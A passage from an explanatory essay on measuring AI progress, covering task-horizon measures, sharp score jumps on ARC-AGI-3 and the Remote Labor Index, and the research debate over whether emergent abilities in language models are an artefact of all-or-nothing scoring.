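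Some real tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a missing file or a request that nobody could fulfil. If one task in five were like this, no AI could succeed more than 80% of the time even at very short tasks, and even the most capable AI would have an 80% horizon close to zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. They matter to a manager deciding how much work to hand over, but they make the 80% horizon a poor measure of capability.

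He is right that nobody should read METR's curve as a forecast of when AI will do a month of ordinary work without help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. But models can perform poorly on messy work and still be improving rapidly. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October.

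### Jumps in benchmark scores

Some benchmark scores have risen so fast that they hardly look like a curve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, whose rules and aim the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

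GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with surrounding software that suited it, which shows how much results depend on that software. Developers had also had eight months to learn what kind of test this was. The rise in scores therefore only partly reflects greater general ability, though a model probably could not do so well without getting much better at exploring unfamiliar games.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

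Neither result requires a sudden leap in ability. If ability rises steadily, a percentage score follows an S-curve, which is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply through the middle. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, which is nearly five doublings in 13 months. That is very fast, but there are too few measurements to tell whether the improvement came steadily or all at once.

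The scores also show that AI's abilities are uneven. The same generation of models that gets everything right in a set of unfamiliar games still fails most freelance projects and doesn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A single curve of "AI progress" averages abilities that are at very different levels and may be improving at very different speeds.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

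Researchers had already argued about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of tasks that larger models could do and small ones could not do at all. In arithmetic, for example, performance stayed close to zero through several large increases in computing power and then rose steeply. They called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results by extrapolation.

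Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets marks only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model gets steadily better at individual digits, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

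When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in scores became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. By scoring ordinary image-recognition systems in a similar way, they made those systems seem to acquire abilities suddenly too.

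Their explanation probably accounts for many of the jumps, but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Even with a smooth scoring method, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

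A jump can also matter even if it comes from the scoring. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and clients often won't pay for a project that is nearly good enough, which is why the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for near misses. Steady progress in the underlying skill could therefore cause a sudden change in how much paid work AI can do.

The smooth measure is also much easier to find after an ability has appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which ability to study, so they could look for a score that had risen gradually before the ability appeared. A forecaster has to choose the measure in advance, without knowing which abilities will matter or how close to correct a model's work must be to be useful.
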